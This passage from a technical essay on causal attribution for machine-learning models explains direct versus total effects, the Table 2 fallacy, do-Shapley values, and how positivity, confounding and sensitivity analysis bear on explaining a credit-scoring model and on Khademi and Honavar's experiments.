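Li, Tran and colleagues (2022) built a method on this advantage in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*. They define the explanatory causal effect of a yes-or-no input as the change in the probability of a positive prediction when that input goes from 0 to 1 and every other input stays fixed. This is a direct effect on the prediction. They point out that estimating the total effect requires a causal graph of the inputs, and data usually fit many such graphs equally well.

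The method needs only the part of the graph next to the output. It first searches the table for the inputs on which the prediction directly depends, called its parents. It then estimates each parent's effect by adjusting for the other parents, and assigns every other input an effect of zero. Because the analyst matches records only on the parents, fewer combinations of values need records than if the analyst adjusted for every input. But the search relies on statistical tests of independence, so it can miss a parent when the table is small. It also assumes that the table includes all common causes of its variables.

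Whether Sarah needs the direct or the total effect depends on her question. The explanation the Court of Justice suggested, about a change in the customer's data, describes a direct effect if only one entry changes. If she is deciding whether to look for a stable job, the total effect is more useful, although some of it may take years to appear.

### The Table 2 fallacy

Readers of medical research often confuse the two kinds of effect. In a typical epidemiology paper, the first table describes the patients, and the second lists a coefficient for each variable, all from one regression. Westreich and Greenland (2013) warned in *The Table 2 Fallacy* that readers tend to interpret all these coefficients the same way, even though they can measure different things.

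In one example, a study tests whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke over ten years. Age affects smoking, age and smoking both affect the risk of infection, and all three affect stroke. A regression of stroke on all three variables gives the total effect of HIV, because HIV does not affect age or smoking. But the coefficients for smoking and age are only direct effects. The smoking coefficient leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making infection more likely, and the age coefficient leaves out everything that age does through smoking or HIV. A reader who takes these coefficients for total effects will misjudge how much smoking and age matter.

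DAGitty's *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a teaching page from a website about causal diagrams, notes that the error can even reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose the lender's model subtracted 5 points for a stable job instead of adding 20. People with stable jobs would still gain an average of 6 points because they would more often get the 10 points for owning a home. The direct effect would be −5, but the total effect would be −5 + 6 = +1. Someone who read the −5 as advice would avoid a stable job even though it raises the score on average.

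Khademi and Honavar fit a separate model for each input, but this does not solve the problem because they adjust for all the other inputs every time. Westreich and Greenland recommend separate models with a different set of covariates in each. If having a job leads to owning a home, an analyst who wants the total effect of a job has to leave home ownership out of the adjustment, but still has to adjust for jobs when estimating the effect of home ownership. Khademi and Honavar's list is consistent, since every entry is a direct effect, but a reader can still mistake it for a list of total effects.

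Westreich and Greenland also describe a problem that mostly does not affect predictive models. Suppose something unmeasured, such as diet, affects both smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient is still correct, because adjusting for smoking blocks the link between diet and HIV, but the smoking coefficient is wrong because it includes some of the effect of diet.

The age coefficient is also wrong. Age and diet both affect smoking, so smoking is a collider, a variable with two causes on the same path. Comparing people with the same smoking habits makes age and diet correlated, even if they are unrelated in the population. For instance, if an older person smokes as little as a younger one, a difference in diet may be the reason.

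Hidden causes are not a problem for a credit score if the table contains all of the model's inputs, because diet, like age in the first credit example, can affect the score only through those inputs. Hidden causes become a problem again when we use the model to study the real outcome.

### When a model's effect points to a real cause

A model can be accurate and still have effects that make no sense as claims about the world. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

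G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes. A reading of 125 could come from a patient with diabetes who ate nothing, since 85 + 40 = 125. It could also come from a healthy patient who ate 100 units of carbohydrate, since 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 125. For a given reading, a good model therefore predicts a lower risk of diabetes when the breakfast was larger.

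This direct effect correctly describes the model, but a large breakfast does not prevent diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose, which makes it a collider, and the model holds it fixed. The conditional Shapley value of breakfast is misleading in the same way, so conditional Shapley values do not reliably find real causes either. They worked for the leukaemia genes in a simulation where the genes caused the response and the response did not affect the genes.

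Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, worked out when an effect in a model does indicate a real cause. Their measure is the average causal effect of changing an input from 0 to 1. Their main theorem has four conditions:

- The data come from a causal graph, and variables are independent only where the graph implies it.
- The model gives exactly the right probability of the outcome for each combination of inputs.
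- There are no unobserved variables.
- No input is an effect of the outcome, even indirectly.

According to the theorem, under these conditions the average effect is non-zero if and only if the attribute is a direct cause of the outcome. The breakfast example violates the last condition, and a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales without weather data violates the third.

The theorem seems to go too far in implying that a direct cause must have a nonzero average effect. Its effects on different people can cancel out, as those of home ownership did in one of the earlier credit models, so an average of zero is weak evidence that an attribute does not matter. The theorem also concerns only whether an attribute is a direct cause, so an attribute that works entirely through other inputs gets zero, however large its total effect.

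Real data nearly always have unobserved variables, so Cheng and colleagues also consider hidden causes of the outcome. They call a recorded attribute an activator if it affects a hidden cause, and a proxy if a hidden cause affects it. Activators and proxies both have non-zero effects in the model, and they accept both as substitutes for the hidden cause.

The difference between activators and proxies matters to anyone who plans to act on the explanation, because only changing an activator changes the outcome. Cooling a thermometer, for example, does not cure a fever. Some inputs that are neither activators nor proxies can also have non-zero effects. Cheng and colleagues show that testing whether the input is independent of the outcome removes many of these false findings, and the rest were rare in their experiments.

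They advise against any causal reading if a hidden cause has no recorded causes or effects. This standard is hard for a lender to meet, since borrowers default because of illnesses and divorces that may leave no trace on an application form.

### Methods that target the real outcome

Some researchers now estimate real-world effects directly instead of trying to infer them from a predictive model. The marginal Shapley values that Janzing and colleagues recommend are of limited use for this. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) point out in *FADO* that these values match the effects of real interventions only if no attribute affects another. Janzing and colleagues did not need that assumption because they were changing only the inputs to a model.

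One alternative is the do-Shapley value, which defines v(S) as the expected outcome if someone changed the world to set the attributes in S and let the consequences follow. The outcome can be a model's output or a real event such as repayment. For example, suppose an applicant has a stable job (A = 1) and a home (B = 1), jobs lead to homes, and the score is 10 + 20A + 10B. Her score is 40 and the average is 25, so each version of the Shapley value divides the 15-point difference between her two attributes.

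| | Conditional | Marginal | do-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable job | 8.5 | 10 | 11.5 |
| Home ownership | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 |

The do-Shapley value gives more credit to the job because the job also makes home ownership more likely. If we set the job first, the expected score rises by 13, which is the job's total effect, including its effect through home ownership. If we set home ownership first, the job adds only its direct contribution of 10. The do-Shapley value is the average of the two, 11.5.

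*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) made do-Shapley values easier to compute. Earlier work needed a separate formula for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n attributes. Parafita and colleagues instead train one structural causal model on the data and use it to simulate every intervention.

In one example from Parafita and colleagues, age affects education and seniority, which affect salary. The marginal Shapley value of age is zero for every employee, although being older raises the probability of a high salary by 0.4 under the simulation's equations. Zero is the correct direct effect, since age has no effect on salary once education and seniority are fixed, but Parafita and colleagues take it as a failure of marginal values.

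The analyst has to supply the causal graph, and Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to mistakes in it. Even with the right graph, hidden common causes can make an intervention's effect impossible to determine from data. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) proved in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that if the data determine the effect of intervening on each single attribute, they also determine the effect of intervening on any combination of attributes. With 20 attributes, the analyst therefore has to check 20 interventions instead of about a million.

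The Causal Attribution Score starts from a list of actions that somebody could take. In *CAS*, Georgiades and Varnava (2026) estimate the combined effect of all the actions on the real outcome for a given person, divide this effect among the actions with Shapley values, and convert the results into shares that add up to 1. In simulations where they knew the true shares, the average error was 0.107, compared with 0.173 when they estimated each action's effect separately and 0.213 when they gave everybody the same population-wide shares. The advantage over separate estimates came from interactions between the actions and disappeared when there were none.

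Georgiades and Varnava also applied a related score to an experiment that offered unemployed people in Pennsylvania a bonus for finding work. Having exactly one dependent ranked 13th among the predictors of how long people stayed unemployed, but 2nd among the variables that explained differences in the bonus's effect. A variable can thus be unimportant for predicting an outcome but useful for deciding whom to help. The ranking does not mean that having a child would change anyone's response to the bonus, and Georgiades and Varnava don't claim that it would.

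FADO estimates effects from the table alone, without a causal graph or a list of actions. Flaxman and colleagues generated many artificial tables from random causal models, so they knew each column's effect on the outcome. They then trained a neural network to predict these effects from the table. For each column, the network predicts the total effect of moving the column from one standard deviation below its mean to one above.

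On new artificial tables with five columns, linear relations and non-Gaussian noise, FADO's estimates correlated at 0.98 with the true effects, compared with 0.51 for SHAP. SHAP measures predictive importance rather than causal effect, so its low score mainly shows how much the two can differ. FADO's correlation fell to 0.79 with Gaussian noise and 0.83 with hidden confounders. In those settings, different causal models can produce the same table, and the network can only average over them, weighted by how common they were in its training data.

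Flaxman and colleagues also tested FADO on a real marketing experiment that randomly assigned customers to receive an e-mail. They added a column containing a noisy copy of the outcome, which was whether the customer visited the shop's website. Changing that column could not affect anyone's visit, but FADO estimated its effect as +1.03. It estimated the e-mail's effect as −0.01, which was too low. As with glucose and diabetes, the table contained an effect of the outcome, and FADO treated it as a cause.

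## When do the records determine the effect?

FADO did worst on tables that several different causal models could have produced, and more records of the same kind would not have helped. Data "identify" an effect if an unlimited supply of such data would leave only one possible value for it. To identify effects from observational data, Khademi and Honavar rely on four standard assumptions: consistency, no interference between cases, unconfoundedness and positivity. In medicine, people argue mostly about unconfoundedness. When the outcome is a model's output, unconfoundedness can hold by definition, and positivity becomes the main difficulty.

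### Consistency and interference

Consistency means that the recorded outcome of a case with treatment t is Y(t). For a model, the recorded output must equal f applied to the recorded inputs. This can fail if the log rounds incomes to the nearest thousand, or if it records the score after a loan officer changed it.

No interference means that one applicant's inputs do not affect another's output. This holds if the model scores each application separately. It fails if the lender converts scores into ranks, because a strong applicant then lowers the ranks of weaker applicants.

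Khademi and Honavar also require every treated case to receive the same version of the treatment. This condition is hard to meet in employment research, since a nurse and a miner may both have stable jobs that affect their lives differently. It is trivially met when the treatment is an input to a model, because both jobs enter the calculation as the number 1.

### Why unconfoundedness can hold by definition

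A drug study is confounded if doctors give the drug to patients who look ill in ways that nobody wrote down. Unconfoundedness rules this out by requiring the treatment's value to be independent of the potential outcomes, given the covariates.

Suppose that f is a fixed function and the table contains all of its inputs. Then the proof of unconfoundedness takes three steps:

1. The potential outcome at treatment value t is Y(t) = f(t, V), where V is the vector of covariates.
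2. Among cases with V = v, this is f(t, v), which is the same number for every case.
3. A constant is independent of every variable, including the treatment T.

Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, prove a more general version. If U = g(V) for some function g, then U is independent of any variable W given V, because for any sets S and S′

P(U ∈ S and W ∈ S′ | V) = 1[g(V) ∈ S] × P(W ∈ S′ | V) = P(U ∈ S | V) × P(W ∈ S′ | V)

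V determines whether U is in S, so given V, that event has probability 0 or 1 and factors out. If U is all the potential outcomes and W is the treatment, this gives unconfoundedness.

Cornish and colleagues study digital twins, which are simulations of real processes such as a patient's physiology. They think these processes are rarely deterministic enough for this result to apply, except perhaps in low-level physics or engineering. A trained model running on a computer is usually deterministic enough.

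The proof does not depend on how the inputs came about, so it holds even if they have hidden causes, such as an applicant's age.

Khademi and Honavar say that unconfoundedness can't be tested from observational data alone, and that checking it requires a structural causal model, which somebody has to assume or derive. That is correct when the outcome is a real event such as repayment. But for a fixed model, unconfoundedness follows from having a complete table, and the company's engineers can check whether the table is complete.

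If the table contains every input of a fixed function, two records with the same inputs must have the same output, which an analyst can check. A similar check would reveal little in medicine, where two patients with identical charts can respond differently to a drug by chance.

### What happens when an input is missing

Suppose the lender's model is again 10 + 20A, where A is a stable job and B is home ownership, but the lender deletes A from the 100 records before giving them to the analyst.

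| Home owner (B) | Applicants who scored 30 | Applicants who scored 10 |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 40 | 10 |
| no | 10 | 40 |

There are no covariates left to balance, so every weighting method gives all the records the same weight. The estimated effect of home ownership is again 12, the same as the naive estimate, although the true effect is 0.

The analyst can see that something is wrong because owners have two different scores, but the missing input is only one possible reason. A model that assigns scores at random, giving 30 to owners with probability 0.8 and to non-owners with probability 0.2, would on average produce the same table. In that model, home ownership would raise the average score by 12, so the table fits both an effect of 0 and an effect of 12.

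Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, summarize the bias from an omitted variable as its "impact times its imbalance". A has an impact of 20 points and an imbalance of 0.6, the difference between owners and non-owners in the share with stable jobs, so the bias is 12 points. A hidden input with no imbalance causes no bias, so the log can omit an input that is unrelated to the treatment once the analyst has adjusted for the other inputs.

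An example from Cornish and colleagues shows that records of a deterministic process may not determine an input's effect. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but sends a car with old pads into a skid. Drivers who know their pads are old avoid braking hard. If the data omit the age of the pads, hard braking appears to work well for every car, even if the laws of physics fully determine each stop.

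### Positivity carries the burden

Now suppose the table includes both inputs, but A always equals B. Fifty applicants have a stable job and a home and score 30. The other fifty have neither and score 10. Many models would produce these records.

| Model | Job and home | Neither | Job only | Home only | Effect of home ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 20A | 30 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 + 20B | 30 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
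| 10 + 10A + 10B | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

The models differ only for applicants who have a job but no home, or a home but no job, and the table has no such applicants. The models therefore produce the same table, and no estimator can tell them apart from it. More records of the same kind would not help. Software might report an error, drop one of the inputs or split the 20 points between them, but that choice would depend on the software and not on the lender's model.

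Unconfoundedness holds for all three models because each is a fixed function with all its inputs recorded. But positivity, also called overlap, fails. It requires every treatment value we compare to be possible at every combination of covariates that occurs.

Khademi and Honavar state this condition too weakly. For a continuous treatment, they require its conditional density given the covariates to be "non-negative", which is true of every density, when it has to be strictly positive. For a discrete treatment, they require each value to have a non-zero probability, but they do not say that this must hold at each combination of covariates. The 100 applicants above satisfy their version, since half of them own homes. These may be slips in the wording, because elsewhere they ask for a sample of inputs that is "sufficiently large and diverse", and the 100 applicants are not diverse enough to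 meet that requirement.

In medicine, a lack of overlap can raise doubts about whether the causal question makes sense. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, notes a philosophical difficulty in imagining the other potential outcome of someone who was certain to get the treatment, or certain not to. This difficulty doesn't arise with a model, because anyone who can run it can compute a definite score for an applicant with a job but no home, even if no such person has ever applied.

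Many models violate positivity because some of their inputs are calculated from others. Suppose a lender's model receives income, debt and the ratio of debt to income. No applicant can have a higher income with the same debt and ratio, so the records cannot determine the direct effect of income. A sensible remedy is to treat income and debt as the inputs and let the ratio change with them. Nearly duplicate inputs, such as some of the voice measurements in Khademi and Honavar's Parkinson's data, cause a milder form of the problem.

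### Why more inputs make overlap harder

Analysts in ordinary observational studies often add covariates to make unconfoundedness more plausible. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that this makes overlap less plausible, because more covariates usually predict the treatment better.

Suppose half of all applicants have a stable job, and 100 other yes-or-no inputs are each "yes" for 60% of people with a stable job and 40% of people without one, independently within each group. Each "yes" multiplies the odds of a stable job by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each "no" divides them by 1.5. A typical applicant with a stable job has 60 yeses and 40 noes, so the odds are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. Each input is a weak clue, but together they leave almost no comparable applicants who lack a stable job.

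Most estimators need strict overlap, which means that the probability of treatment lies between η and 1 − η for every case, for some fixed η above zero. D'Amour and colleagues prove that this limits how much the covariates can differ between the treated and untreated groups. If half the cases are treated and the p covariates are uncorrelated within each group, with a standard deviation of 1, the average difference in their means can be at most

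√( 1/(η(1 − η)) − 4 ) / √p

For η = 0.1, the limit is 0.84 standard deviations with 10 covariates, 0.27 with 100 and 0.08 with 1,000. In the job example, the difference is about 0.41 standard deviations for each of 100 inputs, so strict overlap at η = 0.1 is impossible. Strict overlap fails for every η if even one covariate is normally distributed in both groups with different means or variances.

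The limit is looser when the covariates are strongly correlated, since a hundred inputs that all measure the same thing provide little more information than one. This helps less when explaining a model, because each input is used as the treatment in turn, and when the treatment belongs to a correlated group, the covariates include the other members of that group, which predict it.

Analysts often respond to poor overlap by trimming, which means dropping the cases whose treatment is nearly certain given the other inputs. D'Amour and colleagues show that if the analyst keeps only cases with a treatment probability between η and 1 − η, the share kept is at most the error rate of the best possible classifier of treatment, divided by η. For example, if the other inputs predict who has a stable job with 99% accuracy, trimming to probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 keeps at most 0.01/0.1 = 10% of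 the applicants. The estimate is then an average effect for these unusual applicants, which may differ from the average for all applicants.

Assumptions about f can reduce the need for overlap. If the effect of a job is the same for everyone, we can estimate it from the few applicants who overlap and apply it to the rest. If the output depends on only a few inputs, we need overlap only in those, which is why Li and colleagues' method needs fewer combinations of values. But the model is a black box, so the analyst has to use the same records to check either assumption.

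### What a standard error means when there is no noise

In a drug trial, the standard error reflects differences in how similar patients respond. A fixed model always gives the same output for the same inputs, so a standard error for its effects must measure something else.

In the weighted credit table with both A and B, the estimated effect of home ownership is 0. If the regression contains only home ownership, owners and non-owners each have scores of both 30 and 10, and a common formula that allows for unequal weights gives a standard error of 2.5. Adding A makes the regression fit every score exactly, which reduces the standard error to 0. The model and the records have not changed, so the 2.5 points came from leaving A out of the regression.

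If the records are a random sample of applicants, a p-value from the first regression still measures how easily the chance selection of applicants could have produced the estimate. But it assumes that the regression has the right form. If the form is wrong, the resulting error remains as the number of records grows, while the standard error shrinks towards zero. A large table can therefore give a very small p-value for an effect that does not exist.

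The theory of efficient estimation seems to offer reassurance. D'Amour and colleagues give the standard lower limit on an estimator's variance, which is proportional to

E[ Var(Y(1) | V) / e(V) + Var(Y(0) | V) / (1 − e(V)) + (τ(V) − τ)² ]

e(V) is the probability of treatment, τ(V) is the average effect among cases with covariates V, and τ is the overall average effect. The first two terms are the penalty for poor overlap. For a fixed function they are zero, because the output does not vary once we know all the inputs. But the limit applies to very large samples, in which the analyst has effectively learned f wherever there are data. In a sample of ordinary size, the analyst still has to approximate f between the recorded points.

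Poor overlap magnifies the errors in this approximation. Let T̃ be the part of the treatment that a linear regression on the covariates does not predict. If the fitted outcome model misses a part e of the output, the estimated slope is wrong by

Cov(T̃, e) / Var(T̃)

If the treatment has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of r with its prediction, then Var(T̃) = 1 − r². The error in the slope is largest when e is perfectly correlated with T̃. The table shows this largest error when e has a standard deviation of one point.

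| Correlation r | Remaining variation, 1 − r² | Largest error in the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 7.1 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 22 |

*Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) describes the same amplification for omitted variables. At r = 0.99, applicants with the same covariates typically differ in the treatment by about 0.14 standard deviations, so an analyst who reports the effect of a one-standard-deviation change is extrapolating far beyond these differences.

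### Outputs that are not a fixed function

Some models use random numbers, so the same inputs can give different outputs. We can write such a model as f(T, V, ε), where ε is the random draw. If the computer draws ε independently of the inputs, unconfoundedness still holds, and the analyst estimates an effect on the average output. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) makes a similar assumption for language models that keep no state between requests. Given the input, their output depends only on internal randomness, not on who is asking. This assumption covers only the model's output. An analysis of user satisfaction may still be confounded, because users choose which language model to ask, and their unrecorded circumstances can affect both that choice and how well the answer serves them.

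Randomness also weakens the test for missing inputs, because identical records can have different outputs even when the table includes every input.

The output of a model with memory also depends on the model's past, which the table may omit. For example, a fraud detector might raise its score at a card's third purchase within an hour. The score for that purchase then depends on the records of two others, which violates the assumption of no interference. Adding the history as a covariate makes the output a fixed function of the recorded inputs again, but a history can contain hundreds of values, and hardly any two cards have the same one, so there is little overlap.

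Updating the model during the recording period causes the same problem, because the model's version is then a hidden input. Suppose a lender adds 20 points to everyone's score in July, and 20% of applicants own homes before July and 80% afterwards, with equal numbers of applicants in each period. Owners will score 0.6 × 20 = 12 points higher on average even if neither version uses home ownership. Including the date in the analysis removes this difference if both owners and non-owners applied in each period. If the versions treat home ownership differently, the pooled effect is an average over two models, one of which the lender may no longer use.

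### Records of only some outputs

Lenders may keep full records only of the applications they approve. In medicine, selecting patients by their outcomes is a well-known source of bias. Selection is less harmful when the model is fixed and the records include all its inputs, because each remaining record still shows the correct value of f for its inputs.

If a lender's model is 10 + 20A + 10B, where A is 1 for applicants with a job and B is 1 for those who own a home, deleting all scores below 20 removes everyone with neither. Among the remaining applicants with a job, homeowners score 40 and the others 30, so the estimated effect of owning a home is 10, which is correct. Among those without a job, only homeowners remain, with no one to compare them to. The records no longer determine the effect for that group unless we assume it is the same as for people with jobs. The table has the least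 information about rejected applicants, who are the people most likely to ask for an explanation.

Selection is worse when outputs are random or an input is missing. Suppose the score is 10 + 20A + ε, where ε is 0 or 20 with equal probability. Applicants with a job score 30 or 50, and those without score 10 or 30. If the lender keeps only records with scores of 30 or more, the average is 40 for applicants with a job and 30 for those without, so the estimated effect of a job is 10 instead of 20. The estimate is too low because all the remaining applicants without a job have ε = 20, but only half of those with a job do. The same bias occurs if ε is a missing input, even if it was unrelated to employment among all applicants.

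### What an analyst can check

The records can contain evidence against each of these conditions, but they cannot prove that any of them holds.

| Condition | Evidence against it | Why the evidence might be absent |
|---|---|---|
| The output is a fixed function of the recorded inputs | Records with the same inputs and different outputs | Few records share all their inputs |
| The model did not change | Outputs for the same inputs that differ before and after some date | The same inputs rarely recur |
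| Cases do not affect each other | Outputs for the same inputs that depend on earlier records | The log omits the order of the cases |
| Positivity | A classifier that predicts the treatment almost perfectly from the covariates | The table is too small to train a good classifier |
| The log includes all outputs | No outputs on one side of a cutoff | The company selected records by some other criterion |

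The classifier test follows from another result of D'Amour and colleagues. If strict overlap holds with bound η, no classifier can predict the treatment with accuracy above 1 − η. An accuracy of 95% on new records is therefore strong evidence against strict overlap with η = 0.1.

A table can also pass the first test when an important input is missing. If the model is 10 + 20A, A always equals home ownership (B), and the lender deletes A from the table, then every owner scores 30 and every non-owner scores 10. No records contradict each other, and home ownership appears to have an effect of 20, although the model doesn't use it. The analyst would have to learn about the missing input from somebody who knows the system.

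### Bounds on the effect

Khademi and Honavar mention three remedies for hidden confounders: finding and adjusting for them, using instrumental variables, and estimating bounds instead of a single effect.

Bounds require the fewest assumptions. The economist Charles Manski proposed replacing each missing potential outcome with its lowest and then its highest possible value. In the credit records without A, suppose scores always lie between 10 and 30. The 50 owners average 26, and the 50 non-owners would have averaged between 10 and 30 if they had owned homes. The average score if everyone owned a home is therefore between 18 and 28. The non-owners average 14, so the same reasoning gives a range of 12 to 22 if nobody owned one. The effect of home ownership is then between 18 − 22 = −4 and 28 − 12 = 16.

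This range includes the true effect of 0, but it is 20 points wide, as wide as the range of possible scores. For a yes-or-no input, bounds of this kind always include zero, so they can never show that the input has an effect. Cornish and colleagues prove that such bounds cannot be narrower without further assumptions.

The records can still refute a claim. Suppose the lender said that the average score would be 29 if everyone owned a home. These records would prove that wrong, since the upper limit is 28. Cornish and colleagues use this approach to look for errors in digital twins. They tested whether predictions from the Pulse Physiology Engine, a simulator of human physiology, fell outside the bounds computed from intensive-care patients' records. An auditor could test a company's statements about its own model in the same way, even if some inputs are hidden.

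The records also bound the effect when A always equals B and the table includes both. The two missing scores must each lie between 10 and 30, so the effect of home ownership lies between 0 and 20. This range is also 20 points wide, and it would be the same if the lender deleted A.

### How strong would a hidden input have to be?

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden variable would have to be to change the conclusion. For a linear regression, Cinelli and Hazlett write the size of the bias as

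√( R²_Y × R²_T / (1 − R²_T) ) × s_Y / s_T

The variation left in the treatment after accounting for the covariates has standard deviation s_T, and the hidden variable explains a share R²_T of it. s_Y and R²_Y are the corresponding quantities for the output, after accounting for both the covariates and the treatment.

In the credit records without A, s_Y is 8 and s_T is 0.5, so their ratio is 16. The model is a fixed function, so the hidden job explains all the variation in the score that home ownership doesn't, and R²_Y is 1. The correlation between jobs and homes is 0.6, so R²_T is 0.36. The bias is √(0.36/0.64) × 16 = 12, which is the whole estimate.

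Cinelli and Hazlett propose summarizing an estimate's sensitivity with the robustness value, which is the share of both the treatment and the output that a hidden variable would need to explain to eliminate the estimate. Here it is 52%. That figure is too reassuring for a deterministic model with missing inputs, because those inputs explain all of the output that a correct regression leaves unexplained. They would then need to explain only 36% of the treatment to eliminate the estimate. Cinelli and Hazlett recommend also reporting this second figure as an extreme scenario, although it describes the usual situation for such a model.

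Chernozhukov and colleagues extend the formula to estimates from flexible machine-learning models. With R²_Y set to 1, the analyst only needs to judge how well hidden inputs could predict the treatment. Suppose an analyst believes that hidden inputs explain at most 10% of the variation in home ownership. The bias would then be at most √(0.1/0.9) × 16 = 5.3, which would put the effect between 6.7 and 17.3. The calculation is correct, but the true effect is 0, outside this range, because hidden inputs explain more than 10% of the variation.

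Cinelli and Hazlett suggest comparing hidden variables with recorded ones. In a study of violence in Darfur, for example, one might argue that, within a village, gender predicted who was injured better than any unrecorded variable did. For a lender's model, an analyst could measure how well the recorded inputs predict each other and ask whether a hidden input would predict them better. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), an overview of open problems in causal inference, lists how to use such background knowledge in sensitivity analysis as an unsolved problem.

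### Instruments and proxies

An instrumental variable changes the treatment, has no other way of affecting the outcome and is unrelated to the hidden confounders. *An Omitted Variable Bias Framework for Sensitivity analysis of Instrumental Variables* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2021) uses the example of a study of how education affects earnings. The instrument is growing up near a college, which makes education cheaper. The study assumes that growing up near a college affects earnings only by adding years of education.

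For a model, the instrument has to change one entry on the form without being related to any hidden input. Suppose a lender shows a random half of applicants a confusing form, which raises the share who tick "home owner" from 50% to 60%. The analyst divides the change in the average score by the change in the share of ticks. If the score depends only on the hidden input A, the average score stays the same and the estimate is 0/0.1 = 0, which is correct even without A in the table. Random typing errors could also serve as an instrument if the log showed which entries were wrong.

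Events in applicants' lives make worse instruments. A housing subsidy leads more people to own homes, but it also changes their debts, and the lender may use debt as another input. The subsidy would then affect the score through both home ownership and debt.

A proxy, a recorded variable that reflects a hidden one, can also help. *Kernel Single Proxy Control for Deterministic Confounding* (2023) develops a method that uses a single proxy when the outcome is a deterministic function of the treatment and the hidden variable, as it is for a fixed model with a missing input. But the proxy has to carry enough information about the missing input, and an analyst who doesn't know what is missing will have trouble choosing one.

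## What did the first experiments show?

Khademi and Honavar tested the six estimators on three neural networks. One sorts artificial data into two classes, another recognizes handwritten digits, and the last predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings. They kept most of WeightIt's default settings and used a p-value threshold of 0.05. No one seems to have published a repeat of these tests. Li and colleagues later pursued a similar aim with a different method, searching for the inputs on which a prediction directly depends.

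### Artificial data with three relevant inputs

The artificial data and the network that classifies them come from Chattopadhyay and colleagues. Each case has 12 inputs, f1 to f12, and is equally likely to be in class 0 or class 1. f1, f2 and f3 have a mean of 1 in class 1 and −1 in class 0. The other nine have a mean of 0 in both classes, so they carry no information about the class. All 12 are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. Khademi and Honavar generated 1,000 cases and ran them through the three-layer network.

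| Estimator | f1 | f2 | f3 | f12 | p-value for f12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weights | 1.81 | 1.60 | 1.93 | −0.19 | 0.04 |
| Covariate-balancing score | 1.69 | 1.58 | 1.83 | −0.19 | 0.04 |
| Nonparametric balancing score | 1.36 | 1.20 | 1.00 | −0.19 | 0.04 |
| Boosted models | 0.62 | 1.51 | 0.54 | −0.14 | 0.11 |
| Optimization-based weights | 2.53 | 2.67 | 2.26 | −0.19 | 0.04 |
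| Super learner | 1.53 | 1.24 | 1.76 | −0.12 | 0.18 |

All six estimators found effects for f1, f2 and f3 with p-values below 0.01, but the sizes of these effects differed. The estimate for f1 was four times as large with optimization-based weights as with boosted models. The most important input also varied, with f1, f2 and f3 each ranking first under at least one estimator. Khademi and Honavar did not calculate the true effects from the network, so the results don't show which estimates were closest.

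The estimates probably vary so much because of gaps in the data. In every case, f1, f2 and f3 are either all near 1 or all near −1. They vary independently within a class, so the records can show how the output responds to small changes in f1 around 1 or −1. But no case has f1 near 1 while f2 and f3 are near −1, so there is no record of what happens when f1 alone moves from −1 to 1. Positivity fails for that comparison, and the result depends on how each estimator weights the records.

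This test can't show whether causal attribution works better than correlation. Inputs f1, f2 and f3 each have a correlation of about 0.98 with the class, and the other nine have a true correlation of zero, so ranking the inputs by correlation would have picked the same three. The data contain no input like home ownership in the credit example, which correlates with the score although the model ignores it. A harder test would add an input that correlates with the class and set the network's weights for it to zero. The naive estimate for that input would be large, while a good causal estimate would be close to zero.

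The right answer is also uncertain, because we know how the data were generated but not what the network learned from them. A network could classify almost perfectly using f1 alone, since the midpoint between the classes is five standard deviations from each mean. The true effects of f2 and f3 would then be zero, and finding effects for them would be a mistake. Khademi and Honavar note that their result agrees with that of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, who used the network's internal structure, so this network probably does use all three inputs.

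### A false positive among the irrelevant inputs

Khademi and Honavar write that all six methods found effects only for f1, f2 and f3, but in their table f12 has a p-value of 0.04 under four of the methods. By their own definition, the causal attribution from those four should therefore list −0.19 for f12 instead of 0.

Such a result isn't surprising, because with nine irrelevant inputs and independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would lower it to 0.05/12 = 0.004, and f12 would no longer count as significant. f12 may instead have a small real effect, because training rarely sets a network's weights to exactly zero.

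Four estimators agreeing on f12 is hardly better evidence than one. They all used the same 1,000 cases, so any accidental pattern in those cases affected all of them. And since f12 is unrelated to the other inputs, there is almost nothing to balance, so the weights stay close to 1 and the estimators do nearly the same calculation. The estimates for f5, another irrelevant input, also mostly agree, with five of the six at 0.07.

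Khademi and Honavar also use the attribution to explain why the network put two cases in different classes. In one, the first three inputs are −0.89, −1.11 and −0.85, and the network predicted class 0. In the other, they are 0.81, 0.95 and 1.11, and it predicted class 1. The explanation is that the three inputs have values typical of class 0 in the first case and of class 1 in the second. This is reasonable, but comparing the class averages would have given the same explanation. It also doesn't tell us whether changing f1 alone would have changed the predicted class.

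### Handwritten digits

For the second test, Khademi and Honavar trained a network to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images. To make the results easier to display, they estimated the effects of ten summary variables, Z₀ to Z₉, on the network's label instead of the effects of all 784 pixels. The summaries came from an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them.

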